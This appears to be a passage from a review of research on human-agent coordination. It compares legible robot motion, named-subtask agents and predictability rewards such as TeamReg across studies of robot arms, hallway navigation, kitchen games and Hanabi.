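A small experiment in *Promoting Coordination through Policy Regularization in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Barde and colleagues, 2019) shows how much the form of a choice can affect learning. Two agents act as the two wheels of a vehicle, which moves along a track only if both choose "left" or both choose "right", and they lose a point for every step they take to reach the end. When the second agent instead chose between "agree" and "disagree", every combination of moves was still possible, but the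 agents learned much faster because the result of the second agent's choice depended less on what the first did. This worked only because the software had access to the first agent's move in time to match it, which an agent playing with a person doesn't have.

The argument also assumes that the partner's behaviour is fixed, whereas people adapt. Adaptation alone makes no difference, since people who respond only to what they see would respond the same way to an unlabelled agent that made the same moves. But a partner who knows the labels has information that the moves don't provide. In Hu and Sadigh's Hanabi study, people scored far more when they had read the agent's instruction, a gain that an unlabelled agent would not have produced. Wang and colleagues showed that arrows added to end-to-end learners can also provide such information.

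### Splitting the difference in score

Two agents' scores with people can differ for two reasons. One agent may have a higher ceiling, which is what the team scores when the partner correctly anticipates the agent. Or one agent's teams may lose less to misreadings. If A is the score when the partner anticipates the agent, M is the score when the partner misreads it, and p is how often the partner anticipates it, then

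average score = pA + (1 − p)M = A − (1 − p)(A − M)

The last term is the average loss from misreadings. The following numbers are invented.

| | Named agent | End-to-end agent |
|---|---|---|
| Score if anticipated | 140 | 150 |
| Score if misread | 60 | 70 |
| How often people anticipate it | 80% | 50% |
| Average loss from misreadings | 16 | 40 |
| Average score | 124 | 110 |

The named agent's ceiling is 10 points lower, but its teams lose 24 fewer points to misreadings, so it averages 14 points more than the end-to-end agent. That result depends on how often people anticipate the end-to-end agent. Its average is 70 + 80p, where p is the share of the time they do, so it averages more than the named agent's 124 if p is above 67.5%. The named agent needs people to anticipate it more than 62.5% of the time to beat the end-to-end agent's 110. An agent that keeps switching subtasks could fall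 below that level even if every subtask has a clear name.

The measured performance loss therefore depends heavily on the kind of partner. A copy of an agent usually predicts its actions well, so scores with a copy mainly reflect the best the agent can do and can show a loss that disappears with people. In Hanabi, for example, Cyclone scored four points less than Other-Play when each played with its own copy, but slightly more when they played with people.

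An agent can also do better with people without becoming easier to anticipate, by scoring higher when they misread it. Under the formula, if the end-to-end agent in the example scored 110 instead of 70 when misread, it would average 130 and beat the named agent. Broad training could have this effect by teaching an agent to recover when its partner does something unexpected.

Researchers could estimate the ceiling by training a new partner with the finished agent until the pair stopped improving. They could separately estimate how often people anticipate the agent by pausing the game and asking them to predict its next action. None of the human studies described so far did both. A single percentage would still be only a rough summary, because a game contains many decisions and misreading some of them hardly matters.

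### What a list leaves out

Leaving a useful strategy off the list limits how well the agent can perform. HA2's list covers every result of pressing "interact", so it is fairly complete for cooking, but it has no subtask for stepping aside. If a person wants to get past in a narrow corridor, the useful move may be to back into a corner and wait. The manager can only choose among the moves its worker would make for the available subtasks, and nearly all of those lead towards an onion, a dish or a pot. The manager could pick the "unknown" subtask, but the worker was never trained on it.

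Choices can also be too coarse. "Put the onion in a pot" covers every pot with room, and the worker's training favoured the pot that already held more onions. If the person is about to fill that pot, the manager cannot send the worker to the other one. The designers could split the subtask into "left pot" and "right pot". This would raise the best performance the agent could reach and give a partner more information, but it would also lengthen the list of subtasks that the agent must learn and people must remember.

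An agent that commits to a strategy is easier to follow but slower to react. In an example from Sutton and colleagues, an agent that steered by landmarks took 49 more steps than the best route, and requiring it to reach each landmark before turning added another 126.

*Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis, 2026) suggests that people dislike it when a robot commits to a plan without responding to their movements. In the study, 45 people walked up and down a hallway two metres wide, putting stickers on a board at each end. A real robot always travelled the other way, so the two kept meeting head-on. One of the robot's five planners picked a passing side at random in advance, signalled it to the person and didn't change it. Two other planners adapted the side to the person's movements.

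People rated the fixed robot's competence at 5.1 on a nine-point scale, and the adaptive robots' at 5.7 and 5.8. They also thought the fixed robot was more likely to bump into them. However, how much they sped up and slowed down showed that they didn't walk significantly less smoothly with it. The fixed robot's low ratings may also be due to its choosing a side at random. A robot that picked a sensible side and kept to it might have done better.

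The signal also has to convey something the partner needs to know. Another planner made the robot's destination as clear as possible, although the destination was always the far end of the hallway. People walked less smoothly with this robot than with any of the three that signalled a side. Yet their ratings of how quickly and accurately they could tell where the robot was going did not differ significantly among the five planners. Perhaps they thought the question was about the destination, which was obvious in every case.

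### Costs that fall on people

Messages leave the agent's own abilities unchanged but take up the partner's attention. In the formula, they may raise p while lowering both A and M. Suppose reading messages lowers the example team's score by 5 points whether or not the person anticipates the agent. An anticipated move is worth 80 points more than a misread one, so the messages must raise p by 5 ÷ 80, or about 6 percentage points, to make up for the loss. A novice who often misreads the agent could easily gain that much, but an expert who already anticipates it 95% of the time can gain at most 5 percentage points, which fits the slower building times of experts in the Minecraft study.

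Signaling through movement may require less extra attention because people have to watch the agent anyway. In a second hallway study, also with 45 people, Goyal and colleagues found that legible movement still helped distracted people walk smoothly, although participants' ratings didn't consistently reflect this.

An agent's score doesn't account for the work of designing its named strategies, most of which must be repeated for each new game. That work may be worthwhile for a game that thousands of people will play, but it could make the approach impractical for a task that changes every week, even if the resulting agent scored higher. A fair comparison would give the designers of the end-to-end learner the same number of hours, which they could spend recording human games or creating more varied kitchens.

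### The price of a clearer movement

Robot arms provide the most direct measurements of how much extra effort it takes to signal a goal. For the two-armed robot in their video study, Dragan and Srinivasa calculated a predictability score of 0.54 for the direct reach and 0.42 for the exaggerated one. The score is exp(−C), where C measures the effort of the movement by adding up its squared speed, so the exaggerated reach required about 40% more effort. The calculated legibility rose only from 0.63 to 0.67, and viewers got only slightly better at guessing the goal early.

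A planner that optimized only for legibility could incur unlimited cost. With two possible targets, Dragan and Srinivasa's legibility score keeps rising as the arm swings further from the wrong one. They therefore set a maximum for the cost, C, and looked for the most legible movement below it. *Generating Legible Motion* (2013) reports that exaggeration within such a limit made movements significantly more legible to viewers, while exaggeration beyond it raised the cost and reduced legibility.

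The performance loss also depends on the scene. Targets that are close together require a bigger detour. If the true target is the middle one of three, no detour helps, because leaning to either side suggests a different target. With an obstacle in the way, the most legible path may pass closer to the obstacle than people expect.

In *Through the Clutter* (Schmidt-Wolf, Becker and colleagues, 2024), 40 people watched robots reach for one of several objects and guessed which it would be. Two planners designed for legibility did about equally well with five neatly spaced objects, but one did significantly better than the other with twenty objects crowded together. The study didn't include a direct reach for comparison, so it doesn't show how much performance is lost with either planner.

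Recognising a goal early is useful only if the person can act on it. In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, 2015), 18 people prepared tea orders with a robot. The robot reached for a coloured cup, and the person had to work out which one and collect the matching ingredients. The teamwork was more fluent with legible reaches than with predictable ones. But the researchers made every reach last equally long so that they could compare how soon people recognised the goal. The legible reaches were exaggerated and covered more distance in the same time, so the study did not measure any delay from the longer path.

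A more recent experiment did measure the delay. The robot arm in Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), *Legible Shared Autonomy*, helps a person who is steering it with a game controller. It guesses which object the person wants and adds its own movement towards that object. If two objects lie in nearly the same direction, the person can't tell whether the guess is right and has to keep steering. The researchers wanted the arm to reveal its guess, so they scored each possible movement a by

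legibility of a = log P(a | guessed object) − log P(a | most likely other object)

where P is the probability that a person heading for that object would make the movement. The arm then picks the movement with the highest value of λ × legibility − remaining distance to the guessed object. With λ = 0, it heads straight there.

Twenty people first tried a simulated version, which stopped halfway so that they could say which object was the robot's target. They answered correctly 54% of the time with λ = 0, which is barely better than guessing, compared with 96% with λ = 5 and 99% with λ = 10. They rated the collaboration about 7 out of 10 at both higher settings, and some found the clearest movements too assertive.

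Fifteen people then used a real robot arm to reach for one of two boxes 8 centimetres apart. Legible assistance (λ = 1) increased the average reach time by 12%, from 9.9 to 11.1 seconds, and reduced controller use by 27%. That is probably worthwhile for people with motor impairments, whom such arms are meant to help. In a kitchen game with a fixed time limit, a 12% delay on every errand would be a serious drawback unless the partner could use the information to save time elsewhere.

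The researchers didn't interrupt the real arm to ask questions, so the gain in recognition and the loss of time come from different experiments with different values of λ. They also didn't test what happens when the robot confidently guesses wrong. A clear movement would reveal the mistake sooner, but the arm takes more control when it is confident, so the person might also find it harder to correct the mistake.

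### Legible leaders in teams of artificial agents

With artificial agents, researchers can measure recognition and team performance in the same games. In *Teammates, Am I Clear?*, Faria, Melo and Paiva (2025) built teams of two agents. The leader knew the order in which the team had to complete its targets, and the follower had to infer the next target from the leader's moves. One kind of leader took the most efficient route to each target. The other earned rewards for moves that were more likely if it was heading for its true target than for another, so it kept away from the other targets.

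In the first task, the agents collected six food items on a square grid, and both had to be present to pick one up. Faria and colleagues ran about 250 games with each leader on each of seven grids.

| Grids | Time for the follower to recognise each target | Steps to finish the task |
|---|---|---|
| 5×5 | Slightly shorter with the legible leader, not significant (p = .08) | 38 with the legible leader, 39 with the efficient one, not significant |
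| 6×6 and 7×7 | About half a step to one step shorter | Significantly fewer |
| 8×8 | About half a step to one step shorter | 54 with the legible leader, 55 with the efficient one, not significant |
| 10×10, 15×15 and 20×20 | About 8 to 17 steps shorter | Significantly fewer |

With this follower, the legible leader's detours therefore left performance the same or better. On a large grid, an efficient route can pass near several targets before the follower can tell which one the leader is heading for, so the follower has more time to go the wrong way.

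In the second task, two hunters had to surround seven fleeing prey in a set order. On a 10×10 grid, the team needed about 90 steps with the legible leader and 113 with the efficient one. On a 15×15 grid, the follower still recognised the target sooner with the legible leader, but both teams needed about 135 steps. On a 20×20 grid, recognition did not differ noticeably between the leaders, and both teams needed about 315 steps.

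The result on the middle grid is consistent with the detours using up the time that earlier recognition saved. Faria and colleagues suggest that the efficient leader's direct approach gave the prey less chance to gather in groups. They didn't separately measure how much the detours slowed the team, but this would be easy to do by telling the follower the targets in advance. Any remaining difference between the teams would be a difference in the best performance each could reach.

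A legible leader can beat an "optimal" one because the efficient leader was optimal for agents that pursue the same target from the start, whereas the follower had to work out what the target was. The best leader for that follower would account for the follower's uncertainty and signal only when the signal saved more time than it took. People may be better or worse than this follower at inferring a target, so the benefit might be larger or smaller with them.

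### Rewarding agents for being predictable

Another option is to reward agents directly when teammates can predict them. In the method that Roy and colleagues call TeamReg, every agent learns to predict its teammates' next actions while it learns the task. Its training objective is

task reward − λ₁ × (its error in predicting teammates) − λ₂ × (teammates' error in predicting it)

The last part pushes the agent towards actions that its teammates expect. The researchers tested TeamReg on four simulated tasks, training ten teams per task. They also trained agents with λ₂ = 0, which learned to predict their teammates but were not rewarded for being predictable themselves.

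| Task | Ordinary training | Predicting teammates only | TeamReg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread: three agents cover three landmarks | 159 | 183 | 216 |
| Bounce: two agents joined by a spring bounce a ball at a target | 4.0 | 3.8 | 5.8 |
| Chase: two agents trap a faster prey | 834 | 946 | 917 |
| Compromise: two agents joined by a spring each have their own landmark | 18.1 | 12.9 | 8.8 |

On Spread, rewarding agents for being predictable reduced their teammates' prediction errors and raised the score by about 18% compared with having agents predict teammates without that reward, so there was no sign that it hurt performance. Being predictable may have helped the agents explore in a more orderly way before they had earned any points for the task. Roy and colleagues also count Bounce as a significant improvement, but the evidence is weak because scores varied so much between training runs. The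 differences on Chase are also well within the normal variation.

TeamReg halved the score on Compromise, the only task in which each agent earned its own reward. Early in training, one agent often became docile and let the other drag it from landmark to landmark. When the docile agent later discovered its own landmark and started to pull back, the dominant one had never learned to take turns, and both did badly. The worst imbalances occurred when λ₂ was high. Predictability can therefore hurt performance when teammates' interests differ, because it makes an agent easier to exploit.

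The same paper includes a method in which agents choose among four unnamed ways of acting and learn to switch between them at the same moment. It scored 31.1 on Compromise and also beat ordinary training on Spread and Bounce. Here too, agents seem to have benefited from a shared set of unnamed options.

All of these agents trained together, so they could become predictable to each other through habits that would confuse a partner who hadn't trained with them. Making an agent predictable to people would require the formula to use predictions from people or from a good model of them.

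### Comparisons with people

The table lists the main studies with human participants. If the agent was the same in both conditions, a difference in score must come from what people were told or shown, or from chance. Comparisons between different agents give more evidence about which is the better partner, but they can't isolate the effect of names. None of these comparisons established the best possible score for either agent, so they also can't show how much of a difference in scores comes from a difference in those limits.

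| Study | Comparison | Difference in performance | Was understanding measured? | What else differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues | HA2 against end-to-end learners | Over 18% higher | Ratings only; HA2 rated easier to understand | Two levels, the worker's practice and bonuses, the manager's mask |
| Loo and colleagues | HiPT, with unnamed options, against FCP | About 17% higher | No comparable rating | Two levels, bonus for distinct policies |
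| *Designs for Enabling Collaboration* | Hidden tree against a network | Lower in both kitchens | Ratings only | Structure, inputs, number of training partners |
| *Designs for Enabling Collaboration* | Visible tree against the same tree hidden | No significant difference | Ratings only | Nothing in the agent |
| Fernandes and Sardinha | HA2 with messages against HA2 without | 11 points lower, not significant | Ratings only | Nothing in the agent |
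| Paleja and colleagues | Status messages in Minecraft against none | Novices faster, experts slower | Yes, in a separate experiment | Nothing in the agent |
| Wang and colleagues | Arrows showing predicted moves against none | Higher in four of five kitchens | Ratings only | Nothing in the agent |
| Hu and Sadigh | Hanabi instruction shown against hidden | 18.7 points against 7.8 | Ratings only | The instruction may also have taught people to play |
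| Siu and colleagues (2021) | Rule-based SmartBot against learned Other-Play | No significant difference | Ratings only; SmartBot rated easier to understand | Conventions, skill, how each agent was made |
| Dragan and colleagues | Legible against predictable reach | More fluent teamwork | Yes, by the time people took to infer the goal | Only the path; durations were equal |
| Liu and colleagues | Legible against direct assistance | 12% slower, 27% less use of the controller | Yes, in a separate simulation | Only the weight on legibility |
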